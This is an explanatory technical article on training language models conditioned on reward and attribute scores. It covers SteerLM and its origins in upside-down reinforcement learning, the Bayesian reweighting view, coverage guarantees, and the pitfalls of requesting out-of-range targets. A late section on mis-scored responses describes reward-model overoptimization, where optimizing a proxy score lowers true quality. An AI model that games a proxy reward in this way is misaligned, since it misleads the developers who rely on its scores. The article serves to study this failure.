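# Language models conditioned on reward and attribute scores: going beyond the training range, and leakage between attributes

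## How a language model is trained to produce a requested score

A large language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that depends on all the text before it. Developers can include in that text a *score label*, which indicates how good, how long or how technical the response is. A *conditioned model* is a language model trained to generate a response given both a prompt and a score label. After training, the user chooses the label's value, called the *target score*.

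Developers like the method because it takes little compute and lets users choose the scores they want. But requesting the highest score in the training data, or a higher one, may not produce better responses. Requesting a higher score for one attribute, such as helpfulness, may also change another, such as length. Both problems depend on what the model learned from its labels during training.

### Fine-tuning, reward models and attribute ratings

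Supervised fine-tuning takes a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it further on pairs of prompts and responses. For each pair, the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded response more probable given the prompt. The model therefore learns to imitate the responses it is trained on, whether they are good or bad. Developers usually address this by keeping only the responses that score above a cutoff. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*, object that this discards the scores and treats all the remaining responses as equally good.

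A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical estimate of how highly people would rate the response. Its best-known use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the language model to favor responses that score well. The trained model has a single notion of a good response that the user cannot change. A conditioned model instead takes the same kind of score as an input. It also takes less compute to train. In *HELPSTEER*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) used 1,536 GPU-hours to train a conditioned model and 7,168 to train an RLHF model of the same size.

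Attribute ratings split the single score into several. Wang and colleagues use five, each a whole number from 0 to 4. Helpfulness is overall usefulness. Correctness covers both factual accuracy and whether the response does everything the prompt required. Coherence covers clarity and self-consistency. Complexity runs from language that children can follow to text that only an expert could have written. Verbosity runs from terse to long-winded relative to what the prompt calls for, so two responses of equal length can get different ratings. A 4 is good on the first three attributes, but on complexity and verbosity it only means "more". Raters score each response on its own rather than against others, so every response gets absolute scores that can be used in a label.

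### The procedure

Training starts from a set of prompts, responses and scores. The scores can come from human raters, users, an automatic test or a reward model. NVIDIA's SteerLM method (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trains an "attribute prediction model" on human-rated responses, then uses it to score every response again, including those that people had already rated. This extends the labels to data nobody rated and evens out the differences between strict and lenient raters. The relabeling seems to have helped, since on 80 test prompts with GPT-4 as judge, switching from human to predicted labels raised the model from 98.1% to 102.7% of ChatGPT 3.5's score. But relabeling also means that the number in the label is usually one model's estimate of quality.

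The next step turns the score into a label. Li and colleagues sort the scored responses into five bins, with the same number of responses in each, and give each bin its own special token. The bin with the highest scores is the *top bin*. They point out that because every response in a bin gets the same label, the top label teaches the model to produce a typical response from the top bin rather than the best one. They also try labels that state a threshold in words ("a non-toxicity score greater than 0.85"), using each response as an example for every retained threshold it exceeds. Dong and colleagues instead rescale each attribute to a whole number from 0 to 9 and write the attribute names and digits as text. NVIDIA's *Model Alignment by SteerLM Method*, a later tutorial, does the same on the 0 to 4 scale.

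The developer then places the label between the prompt and the response and fine-tunes the model as usual. In the training line below, vertical bars stand in for the control markers. The prompt, response and ratings come from an example that Wang and colleagues gave their raters.

```
[passage on blue light] Summarize the text into 2 sentences. | helpfulness:4,correctness:4,coherence:4,complexity:2,verbosity:2 | Blue light is a type of light with a short wavelength ...
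```

NVIDIA's full string has four more attributes (quality, toxicity, humor and creativity), which work in the same way. The training program minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\log p_\theta\left(y_{i,t}\mid x_i, v_i, y_{i,<t}\right),$$

where $x_i$ is the prompt of example $i$, $v_i$ its label, $y_{i,t}$ the $t$-th token of its response, and $\theta$ the model's parameters. Without $v_i$ this is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The sum runs over response tokens only, so the model gets no practice at predicting the label. It only learns to predict what follows one.

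Poor responses stay in the data. Another response to the blue-light prompt only copied the passage's opening sentence, and it was labeled helpfulness 0, correctness 1, coherence 4, complexity 1 and verbosity 1. The same prompt therefore appears with a good summary under one label and a useless one under another. The model learns to depend on the label because nothing else in the input predicts which summary will follow.

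After training, the developer or user writes a target score where the label appeared in the training data, and the model continues from there. Dong and colleagues set quality and helpfulness to 9 and all other attributes to 0. Wang and colleagues set creativity, humor and toxicity to 0 and all other attributes to 4. In an optional further round of SteerLM, the developer samples responses with quality set to 9, scores them with the attribute prediction model, and trains the model again on the responses with those scores as labels. Dong and colleagues gained half a percentage point from this round. Wang and colleagues found the gain minimal and dropped it.

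Nothing in this procedure forces the response to match the label. *HelpSteer2* (2024) makes this criticism of the original SteerLM, and its revised version of SteerLM adds a training stage that brings the model's outputs closer to the requested values. How closely the response matches the label varies by attribute. When Dong and colleagues raised the toxicity label from 0 to 9 on 100 provocative prompts, the average toxicity measured by an outside classifier rose only from 0.063 to 0.104. The verbosity label had a much larger effect for Wang and colleagues, whose mean response length went from 422 to 1,125 characters.

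### Where the method came from

The idea comes from reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent acts in an environment and collects rewards. Conventional methods often predict the reward each action will bring and pick the action with the best prediction. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, instead used the desired reward as the input and the action as the output. Any record of an agent's behavior can serve as training data, because it correctly demonstrates how to collect exactly the amount of reward the agent received over that period. Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) published the same idea concurrently in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, where they described mediocre behavior as optimal supervision for a mediocre target.

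Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019) presented the first working version in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*. They illustrate the method with a lookup table for a tiny environment. From the starting state, a request for a *return* (the total reward of a sequence of actions) of 2 within one step maps to one action, and a request for 1 within one step maps to another. A request for 1 within two steps maps to the first action, because that action gains 2 and the next step loses 1. In larger environments, a neural network replaces the table. Their agents beat two standard algorithms at dodging fireballs in a video game but did worse than them at landing a simulated spacecraft.

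Researchers tried to exceed the training data from the start. Srivastava and colleagues drew each new target between the mean return of the best episodes so far and one standard deviation above it. Schmidhuber suggested that an agent might request twice the largest reward it had ever achieved, and also proposed "more than this much" commands, a forerunner of threshold labels. But these agents kept acting and adding the results to their training data, so an overambitious target could help by producing new behavior to imitate, whether or not the agent had learned what the number meant.

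Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, used offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed record of past behavior and collects no new data. They trained a transformer (the architecture behind language models) on sequences of return still to come, state and action. At use, they set a target return and subtracted each reward as it arrived. As a control, they imitated only the best-scoring part of the data, without return labels. On simulated robot tasks with plentiful data, imitating the top 10% did as well as conditioning, with an average score of 56.7 against 56.1. On four Atari games with little data, conditioning beat imitation of every such subset in three games, and in the fourth it did worse than imitating the whole record. Low-scoring data can therefore be worth keeping, mostly when data is scarce. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022),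 in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, gave this family of methods its name and proved guarantees for it, provided that the target return occurs in the data.

Text is simpler in one respect, since a response usually gets a single score at the end and the label stays fixed throughout. In 2022, Lu, Welleck and colleagues applied the method to language models in *Quark*. They sampled text from GPT-2, scored it for toxicity, sorted it into five groups, put a reward token for the group in front of each prompt, and trained with a penalty for drifting from the original model. Then they sampled again using the highest-reward token and repeated the cycle. Averaged over prompts, the toxicity score of the worst of 25 continuations fell from 0.527 before training to 0.196 after. A year later, SteerLM replaced the single token with a string of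 several attributes and dropped most of the resampling. *Steerable by Design* (2026) still uses SteerLM-style attribute strings to train a baseline model, though its own method introduces conditioning during pretraining.

### Three meanings of "better than the data"

Suppose a training set holds two prompts, and a reward model with no fixed maximum has scored the responses. The responses to prompt A scored 1, 2 and 3, and those to prompt B scored 2 and 4, so the average is 2.4. If a conditioned model then answers prompt A with a response that scores 3, that response is *better than the average response*. A response that scores 4 is *better than the best response to that prompt*, but it only matches the best response to prompt B. A response that scores more than 4 is *better than the best response anywhere in the data*.

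A model can beat the average training example just by imitating the better ones, and there is decent evidence that labels help it do this. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on the same responses with and without labels. The version trained with labels scored 7.54 on MT Bench, a set of conversation questions that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10, and the version trained without them scored 6.29. Some of that gap may be due to length, since the labelled model's responses were about twice as long and GPT-4 tends to favor longer ones.

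To beat the best response recorded for a prompt, the model has to apply what it learned from other prompts. For example, it has to use what it learned from responses that scored 4 on prompt B when it answers prompt A. Prompts that were not in the training data have no recorded responses, so the natural comparison is with new samples from the *behavior distribution*, the distribution from which the training responses were drawn. A claim that the model beats the best of these samples should state how many were drawn, because the best of a hundred is much harder to beat than the best of four.

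The last claim is the strongest, and it can't be tested on many rating scales. If a training response already has helpfulness 4 out of 4, no later response can score higher, however good it is. Testing the claim requires an open-ended score, such as a game return or the raw output of a reward model, or a separate judge who compares responses directly. This is one reason to take evidence from games seriously here.

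### Four kinds of request

The scores a user requests can differ from the scores of the response. Suppose the training labels include every verbosity score from 0 to 4 and helpfulness scores of 0, 1, 2 and 4 (by chance never 3), but no training response combines helpfulness 4 with verbosity 0.

| Request | Example | What the model saw in training |
|---|---|---|
| Highest seen score | helpfulness 4, verbosity 2 | Responses with exactly this label |
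| Unseen score between seen ones | helpfulness 3, verbosity 2 | Labels on both sides, none at this value |
| Out-of-range label | helpfulness 6, verbosity 2 | Nothing at or beyond this value |
| Unseen combination of seen scores | helpfulness 4, verbosity 0 | Each value separately, never the pair |

A user can request the highest score seen in training, an unseen score between seen ones, or an *out-of-range label*, which is a target above or below every score in the training data. Training directly addresses only the first. An unseen score in between may be harmless if the model treats labels as quantities, and meaningless if each level is an unrelated token. An out-of-range label is impossible in a system like Quark, which has no token above the top one, but easy to request in a system that writes scores as digits. For example, the helper function in NVIDIA's tutorial inserts whatever numbers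 the user supplies into the string without checking their range.

Unseen combinations are probably the kind that users request most often without noticing, because each value looks ordinary on its own. The combinations of attribute values that occur in the training data form its *joint support*. Dong and colleagues stayed within it in their optional resampling round by drawing only on attribute strings from the annotated data, but a user who sets nine attributes by hand has no list of those strings to check.

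*Extrapolation* means producing responses whose measured score lies outside the range seen in training. An out-of-range label doesn't guarantee extrapolation, since a model given a 6 can return an ordinary response that scores 4 or lower. Extrapolation could also, in principle, occur without such a label, if a model given a 4 returned a response better than any it trained on.

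## What asking for the highest score can deliver in the ideal case

Suppose a conditioned model had unlimited training data and learned it perfectly. Given a prompt and a target score, it would generate each response as often as that response occurs among the training responses to that prompt with that score. This ideal is *exact conditioning*. No real model achieves it, but it is a useful baseline for separating the effect of conditioning on the score from the effect of the network's generalization.

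### Conditioning reweights existing responses

Let $p(y\mid x)$ be the behavior distribution, which gives the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $p(r\mid x,y)$ be the probability that this response gets score $r$. There are two ways to write the probability that response $y$ occurs together with score $r$:

$$p(r\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,r)=p(y\mid x)\,p(r\mid x,y).$$

Dividing both sides by $p(r\mid x)$, the share of all responses to $x$ that score $r$, gives Bayes' rule:

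$$p(y\mid x,r)=\frac{p(y\mid x)\,p(r\mid x,y)}{p(r\mid x)}\;\propto\;p(y\mid x)\,p(r\mid x,y).$$

With unlimited data, the training loss is smallest when the model's probabilities equal the left side. The denominator is the same for every response, so it only rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

A reward model always gives a response the same score, so $p(r\mid x,y)$ is 1 for responses that score $r$ and 0 for all others. With human raters, it can be anywhere between 0 and 1. In both cases, a response with $p(y\mid x)=0$ still has probability zero after exact conditioning, which only changes how often the model gives responses it could already produce.

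Brandfonbrener and colleagues derived the same formula for agents that choose actions. *BRAIn* (2024), a method for training language models on feedback, applies the formula to text. The method starts from a fine-tuned model's distribution, multiplies each response's probability by the probability that the response is good, and trains a new model to match the rescaled distribution.

An invented prompt has three possible responses. A has probability 0.6 and scores 4, B has probability 0.3 and scores 6, and C has probability 0.1 and scores 9.

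| Request | A (score 4) | B (score 6) | C (score 9) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 5.1 |
| Top bin, holding 6 and 9 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 6.75 |
| Target of 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Target of 10 | undefined | undefined | undefined | undefined |

A target of 9 leaves only C, which raises the average from 5.1 to 9. C was already in the data, so a developer could get the same result by sampling without a label and discarding responses until one scored 9, which would take ten draws on average.

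If the top bin holds both 6 and 9, B and C keep their ratio of 3 to 1, so the average score is only 6.75. A label meaning "above 5" would give the same average. For a target of 10, $p(r\mid x)$ is zero and the formula divides zero by zero. The conditional distribution is then undefined, so exact conditioning doesn't fall back on C.

So exact conditioning can beat the average response and match the best response to a prompt, but it can't beat the best one.

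The term "existing response" needs a careful definition when a language model wrote the training data. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a model normally gives every token a positive probability, so every finite response has some chance of appearing. In practice, though, many correct responses are so improbable that nobody would ever sample them.

Wu and colleagues studied reinforcement learning on problems with automatically checked answers, which is closely related to using score labels. They prove that conditioning on correctness guarantees a correct answer with the smallest possible change to the original distribution, as measured by KL divergence (a standard way to quantify how far one distribution is from another). It also keeps the relative probabilities of the correct responses the same. As the penalty for drifting from the original model shrinks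 to zero, an idealized form of reinforcement learning approaches this same distribution.

The experimental results look mostly like reweighting. On hard graph-coloring problems, the trained model solved 96% at the first attempt and its base model 12%, but with 2,048 attempts per problem both solved all of them. In each of six pairs of models, the base model failed within the sampling budget on at most 2% of the questions that the trained model solved. One trained model solved 48 questions that its base model didn't, but failed on 175 that its base model could solve. Ideal reweighting raises the probability of every correct response by the same factor, so it wouldn't make any question harder to solve. These losses suggest that real training departs from the ideal, sometimes for the worse.

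### How much improvement to expect

Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities but not the size of the improvement. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, worked out that size for any yes-or-no criterion of success, such as landing in the top bin, and showed that conditioning on success solves a *trust-region* problem. Trust-region methods in reinforcement learning look for the best change to an agent's behavior within a set distance of its current behavior. They limit the distance because their estimates of which actions are good become unreliable further away.

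In Russo's setting, an agent in state $s$ takes action $a$ with probability $\pi_0(a\mid s)$, and every episode ends in success or failure. For text, the state is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far, and the action is the next token. Let $V(s)$ be the chance of success from state $s$, let $Q(s,a)$ be the chance of success after taking action $a$ there, and let $A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$ be the action's advantage. Bayes' rule then gives the success-conditioned policy:

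$$\pi_+(a\mid s)=\pi_0(a\mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}=\pi_0(a\mid s)\left(1+\frac{A(s,a)}{V(s)}\right).$$

For example, a token that doubles the chance of success becomes twice as likely.

The theorem needs two more quantities. The chi-squared divergence measures how far a new policy $\pi$ has moved from the old one:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_a \pi_0(a\mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}-1\right)^2.$$

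*Action-influence* measures how much the chance of success depends on which action the agent happens to take:

$$\mathcal{I}(s)=\sum_a \pi_0(a\mid s)\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{V(s)}\right)^2.$$

It is zero when all the actions succeed equally often, or when the agent always takes the same one.

Russo proved that $\pi_+$ is an exact solution to this problem:

$$\max_\pi \sum_s d(s)\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)A(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_s d^+(s)\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\le\sum_s d^+(s)\,\mathcal{I}(s).$$

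Here $d(s)$ is the expected number of visits to state $s$ under the old policy, and $d^+(s)$ is the same count within successful episodes. The quantity on the left estimates the gain from the new policy, assuming it visits the same states as the old one. The constraint limits how far the policy can move. The data determine this limit, whereas in most trust-region methods the developer chooses it.

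The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. After some rescaling, the quantity to maximize is the average product of two terms, $\pi/\pi_0-1$ and $A/V$. The constraint is that the mean square of the first term can't exceed that of the second. By the inequality, the average product is largest when the two terms are equal, and the formula for $\pi_+$ makes them equal everywhere.

The same equality gives what Russo calls the action-influence identity, which holds at every state:

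$$\frac{\sum_a \pi_+(a\mid s)A(s,a)}{V(s)}=\chi^2(\pi_+\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathcal{I}(s).$$

The relative improvement, the size of the change and the action-influence are all equal. The improvement here is the gain from choosing one action with the new policy and then returning to the old one, and following the new policy throughout gains at least as much. Since action-influence is never negative, exact conditioning on success can't lower the success rate.

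The invented example illustrates the identity if we treat the whole response as one action and the top bin as success. The action-influence is $0.6\times(-1)^2+0.4\times(1.5)^2=1.5$. Conditioning raises the success rate from 0.4 to 1, a relative improvement of 0.6/0.4, which is also 1.5. More generally, if a fixed scoring rule puts a fraction $c$ of the responses in the top bin, the relative improvement is $(1-c)/c$. If the top bin holds a fifth of the responses to a prompt, the success rate rises from 20% to 100%, a relative improvement of 4.

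### When conditioning barely helps

Conditioning improves a policy much less when the outcome depends mostly on chance. Russo's example is a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers. Arm 1 succeeds with probability 0.495 and arm 2 with probability 0.505. The old policy pulls each arm half the time, so it succeeds half the time.

Among the successes, 49.5% come from arm 1 and 50.5% from arm 2, so those are the new policy's probabilities. Its success rate is

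$$0.495\times0.495+0.505\times0.505=0.50005.$$

Always pulling arm 2 would succeed with probability 0.505. Conditioning gains 0.00005 out of a possible 0.005, or 1%. The action-influence is $(0.005/0.5)^2=0.0001$, which matches the relative improvement of 0.00005/0.5. Enough data would easily show that arm 2 is better, but conditioning only chooses each arm in proportion to its share of past successes, and those shares are nearly even.

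A reward model that always gives the same response the same score doesn't create this problem at the level of whole responses, but human approval can. If raters approve one response 49.5% of the time and another 50.5% of the time, an "approved" label hardly distinguishes them.

Russo says this failure can be observed because the policy barely changes. Developers can estimate the change by running the old and new models over successful responses they already have and comparing the full next-token distributions. This requires no new samples or scores, so it seems like an easy way to check whether a top label is worth using. Russo leaves open how well it works in large-scale training.

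Repeating the procedure helps, but slowly. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, proved that repeated conditioning converges to the best policy that uses only actions that the first policy sometimes took. In a one-step problem like the bandit, each round multiplies each arm's probability by its success rate and then rescales the probabilities. The odds in favor of arm 2 therefore grow by about 2% a round, and the agent needs 230 rounds to choose arm 2 at least 99% of the time. Brun and Sun note that picking the action with the highest known reward solves such a problem in a single step.

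Russo calls conditioning a conservative method. It is conservative in that it changes the policy only as much as it improves it, but the change can still be large. In the invented example, a target of 9 raises C from 10% to 100%. The method also restricts how likely rare actions can become. Within a fixed chi-squared limit, the highest probability that a policy can give to a formerly rare action grows with the square root of the action's old probability $\delta$. Under one common KL limit, it grows with $1/\log(1/\delta)$. For a one-in-a-million action, these are about 0.001 and 0.07, ignoring constants.

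The guarantee that conditioning never makes things worse applies only to the success criterion, which may not be the same as quality. Russo turns a graded score into a criterion for which conditioning does not lower the average score, by rescaling the score to between 0 and 1 and counting the response as a success with that probability. In the invented example, with scores divided by 10, this raises the average only from 5.1 to about 5.6. Asking for the top bin or for a 9 raises it far more because the scores in the example are exact. When scores are noisy, a very high cutoff can instead favor responses that scored high by luck.

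The promised improvement is also over the pooled data, not over the best policy that contributed to it. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that learn several tasks from shared experience. Conditioning in effect averages the behavior from all the tasks and then reweights it for each one. In the paper's example, the resulting policies did about 13% worse than the original task-specific ones.

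Something similar could happen with text from two models. Suppose raters approve each response from one model with probability 80% and each response from the other with probability 40%. An equal mixture of the two has an approval rate of 60%. Conditioning on approval raises this to about 67%, still well below the better model's 80%. With a fixed scoring rule this problem doesn't arise, because exact conditioning meets the criterion every time.

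### Why text generation avoids a distribution-shift penalty

The analysis so far assumes that the new policy is exact. A real model only approximates it, and in reinforcement learning small errors can matter more than the training loss suggests. This is usually because of *distribution shift*, where the agent ends up in states that were rare in its training data.

Conditioning on success can cause this even without learning error. Records of winning card games contain both good play and good hands. An agent that imitates the winners can copy their play but not their hands, so it faces situations that were rare in the winning games.

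In text generation, the state after each step is just the old text plus the chosen token, so all the randomness comes from the model's own choices. A model that copies the token probabilities of successful responses will therefore produce each partial text as often as it appears in those responses, and its test distribution will match its training distribution.

Russo puts this in a bound. Let $\rho$ be the overall success rate, $\hat\pi$ the trained model, and $\Delta$ its excess loss on successful responses compared with the exact policy. Then

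$$|\rho(\hat\pi)-\rho(\pi_+)|\le\sqrt{M\Delta/2},$$

where $M$ is the largest ratio, over all states, between how often successful training episodes visit a state and how often the exact policy does. In a random environment $M$ can be large. For text it is exactly 1, so there is no penalty.

The bound gets weaker as responses get longer, because $\Delta$ adds up the excess loss over all the tokens. With 500 tokens and an excess loss of 0.001 per token, $\Delta$ is 0.5 and the bound allows the success rate to be off by 50 percentage points, though the actual error may be much smaller. The result also covers only one response to one prompt. In a longer conversation, or when a model calls outside tools, other people and programs determine part of the text, and $M$ may exceed 1.

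### When the model reaches the target it was given

Russo's results concern success in general, while Brandfonbrener and colleagues asked when an agent achieves the particular return that a user requests. Their guarantee requires three conditions. *Return coverage* means that from every starting state, the training policy achieves the target with probability at least $\alpha$. *Near-determinism* means that each action leads to one predictable reward and next state, except with probability at most $\epsilon$. *Consistency* means that the target goes down by the amount of each reward as the agent collects it.

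If these conditions hold over $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, exact conditioning falls short of the requested return by at most

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2$$

on average. When $\epsilon$ is zero, the shortfall vanishes for any positive $\alpha$. If the target also equals the best achievable return from each starting state, the agent acts optimally. But coverage then requires that the training policy sometimes achieved that best return, so this is again a guarantee of matching the data rather than beating it.

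Single-turn text satisfies consistency automatically, because no reward arrives before the end. Its next states are also perfectly predictable. The reward is predictable if a fixed reward model scores the text, but not if human raters do.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example of how badly a noisy reward can hurt performance. In a version adapted to text, a good response makes up 10% of the data and raters approve it 90% of the time, while a bad response makes up the other 90% and raters approve it 10% of the time. Approved good responses and approved bad responses each make up 9% of the data, so a model conditioned on approval gives the bad response half the time. It gets approval 50% of the time, when always giving the good response would get 90%. Conditioning on disapproval, the only other label, would not fix this.

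For text, return coverage is the condition most likely to fail, because it has to hold for every prompt. Some prompts have no response in the top bin, and the highest achievable score varies by prompt. In the previous section's example, the best response to prompt A scored 3 and the best response to prompt B scored 4. Any single target is either too low for B or outside the data for A. To choose the best covered target each time, a user would have to know the highest score available for each new prompt.

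Continuous scores complicate the definition of coverage, because a raw reward-model output such as 3.7182 may never occur twice. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to this case by requiring a positive probability density at the target instead. Under the paper's assumptions, the gap between requested and actual returns consists of a small bias and an error that shrinks with the square root of the number of training episodes. In simulated robot tasks, however, some of the trained agents exceeded the safety cost they were asked for, and others were far too cautious.

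Low coverage also makes learning harder. With finite data, Brandfonbrener and colleagues' bound on the shortfall in performance grows in proportion to $1/\alpha$. A model can have a low average loss across all labels and still do badly on a label that was rare in its training data. If one target occurs in 10% of the data and another in 0.1%, the bound is 100 times larger for the rarer one, other things being equal.

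They also constructed a fully deterministic environment in which an agent needs about $10^{H/2}$ episodes to learn from a useful target, because high returns require repeating a rarely chosen action many times. A long response could have the same problem. If an excellent answer needs ten good steps, and each has an independent one-in-ten chance under the behavior distribution, only one answer in ten billion is excellent. The data may then contain every good step many times but no excellent answer.

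### When a prompt has no high-scoring training response

A training set can lack a high-scoring response to a prompt because too few responses were sampled. If it contains three independent responses to the invented prompt, there is a 73% chance ($0.9^3$) that none of them is C. In that case, exact conditioning on a 9 is still well defined, since C has a probability of 0.1, but the model is never trained on C as a response to that prompt.

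This is also what normally happens when people use the model, because most of their prompts don't occur in the training data. The ideal case describes what the model should generate, but the model can produce it only by generalizing.

For other prompts, the behavior distribution may contain no such response. The formula then has a zero in its denominator, and Wachi and colleagues apply it only where it is well defined. The model will still generate a response, but we can't use Bayes' rule to predict it, and the training loss doesn't directly constrain it because the loss never includes that prompt together with that score.

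Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested a case like this in a simulation where an agent steers a point toward a goal. The training episodes that began at the test's starting position never reached the goal, while those that began elsewhere did. To succeed, the agent would have to combine the first part of one route with the second part of another, while following a target higher than any episode from its starting position had achieved.

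On an easy version, a small network that saw only the current state and the target did almost as well as conventional reinforcement learning methods. On a harder version, with extra training episodes that led away from the useful route, it did no better than imitating the highest-scoring episodes. Brandfonbrener and colleagues concluded that the agent had succeeded on the easy version by following the most common behavior until it reached a place where the label was informative, rather than because of the label itself.

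A Decision Transformer, which conditions on the whole history, failed even on the easy version. Its actions followed the usual course of training episodes that had begun the same way. A language model also conditions on all the preceding text, but it is trained on far more varied data and may generalize better.

Guarantees for this case need extra assumptions about how scores relate to outputs. *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion* (2023) makes such assumptions for diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. In its simulation, the average reward at first rose almost in line with the target. As the target increased further, the generated samples moved away from the training data, and their average reward began to fall.

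## Why a very high target can select lucky or mis-scored responses

A score label is a measurement of quality, and measurements contain errors. A rater can be in a generous mood, and a reward model can overrate a response for being long. When conditioned on a high score, a model trained on such labels produces good responses, but also poor ones of the kind that got high scores by mistake. If mistakes are more common among the highest scores, raising the target can lower quality, even if the model has learned the distribution of responses at each score exactly.

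### Regression to the mean

Suppose the quality $q$ of the responses to a prompt follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_q^2$. The recorded score is $s=q+e$, where the error $e$ is independent of quality and follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma_e^2$. The average quality of the responses that scored $s$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[q\mid s]=\mu+\lambda\,(s-\mu),\qquad \lambda=\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}.$$

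The fraction $\lambda$ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality. If the mean is 5 and $\lambda$ is one half, responses that scored 9 have an average quality of only 7. This regression to the mean happens even though the errors average zero, because a quality of 7 is much more common than a quality of 9, and some responses of quality 7 score 9 by luck.

Developers can't observe $\lambda$ directly, but they can measure how often a reward model picks the better of two responses. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) uses the same Gaussian model to link this accuracy to lost quality. Under the Gaussian model, the accuracy equals $\tfrac12+\tfrac1\pi\arcsin\sqrt{\lambda}$, so a reward model that is right 75% of the time has a $\lambda$ of one half.

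Regression to the mean makes quality rise more slowly than the score, but it doesn't make quality fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model in place of human judgment, trained proxy reward models on its preferences, and optimized responses against the proxies. The gold score rose, peaked and then fell. They concluded that independent Gaussian noise in the proxy scores couldn't be the whole cause, because it would only have slowed the rise.

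### When the noise varies between responses

True quality can decline as the target rises if some responses have noisier scores than others. Suppose a prompt has two equally common types of response. Steady responses have a true quality of 7 and scores with a standard deviation of 0.5. Erratic responses have a true quality of 5 and scores with a standard deviation of 2. With no label, the average true quality is 6.

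| Target score | Share of steady responses | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 38% | 5.76 |
| 7 | 87% | 6.74 |
| 8 | 63% | 6.25 |
| 9 | 1% | 5.02 |

A score of 9 is four standard deviations above the average for steady responses, but only two above the average for erratic ones. The relative frequencies of the two types at this score are

$$\frac{1}{0.5}\,e^{-4^2/2}\approx 0.0007\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{2}\,e^{-2^2/2}\approx 0.068,$$

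so about 99% of the 9s are erratic responses. Average quality peaks at a target of about 7.1, and for targets above about 8.15 it is lower than with no label.

Grouping scores into bins reduces the problem only if the bins are wide. Responses with scores in the top half have an average quality of 6.58, compared with 6.37 for the top fifth, 6.05 for the top tenth and 5.00 for the top hundredth. Five equal bins, as Li and colleagues used, would be fairly safe here, but a special label for the top-scoring 1% would be worse than no label.

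Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that conditioning on scores above a rising threshold can eventually fail to improve average quality. This happens when the error in the score is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a normal distribution, and quality has a much lighter tail. A huge score is then almost always due to a huge error, so as the threshold rises without limit, average quality falls back to that of the original distribution. If the error has sufficiently light tails and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit.

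Kwa and colleagues then looked at the scores from two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B, gave close to normally distributed scores to 16,000 short texts from a chat model, which suggests light-tailed errors. This is only partly reassuring, because both theorems assume that error is independent of quality, and they think real reward models violate this assumption. The two-type example also violates it. Its errors are normal, but a very high target lowers the quality to 5, below the original average.

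### The argument about luck

In reinforcement learning, the same problem arises when the environment is random. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates it with a gambling task that has three actions. One action always gives a reward of 1. Another gives 1 half the time, but its losses bring its average down to −2.5. The third also loses on average and never gives exactly 1.

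If the data contain each action equally often, two-thirds of the episodes with a return of 1 come from the safe action and one-third from the gamble. An agent conditioned on a return of 1 copies those proportions, so its average return is

$$\tfrac23\times 1+\tfrac13\times(-2.5)\approx-0.17.$$

More data can't fix this, because the gamble did produce a third of the successes. The agent doesn't learn that the same action usually loses more than it gains, because the episodes where it fails have a different label.

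Paster and colleagues proved a general condition for when an agent with unlimited data can reliably achieve a goal that occurs in its data. Knowing that an episode achieved the goal must give no extra information about how the environment responded to the agent's actions. A return of 1 doesn't meet this condition, because an agent that got it must have won any gamble it took.

Their remedy changes the label. A neural network sorts the episodes into clusters that reflect what the agent did but don't help to predict what the environment did next. Each episode is then labeled with its cluster's average return instead of its own. In the gambling task, the best average return rose from −0.02 for a Decision Transformer to 1.0 with the new labels. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, the success rate rose from 57% to 81%. With ordinary return labels, increasing the 2048 data twentyfold,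 to five million steps, made no difference.

### What plays the part of luck in text

Luck can affect the score of a single response if people assign that score, even though the model faces no random environment. Two raters may disagree about the same response, so its label depends on who happened to rate it.

Training a reward model on many ratings averages out much of this noise. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, simulated noisy raters whose choices differed from the gold reward model's in 33.6% of 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold score still grew with the amount of data roughly as it did without noise. SteerLM's relabeling step therefore works somewhat like Paster and colleagues' remedy. It replaces human ratings with a model's predictions, which approximate the average rating of similar responses, so one generous rater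 matters less.

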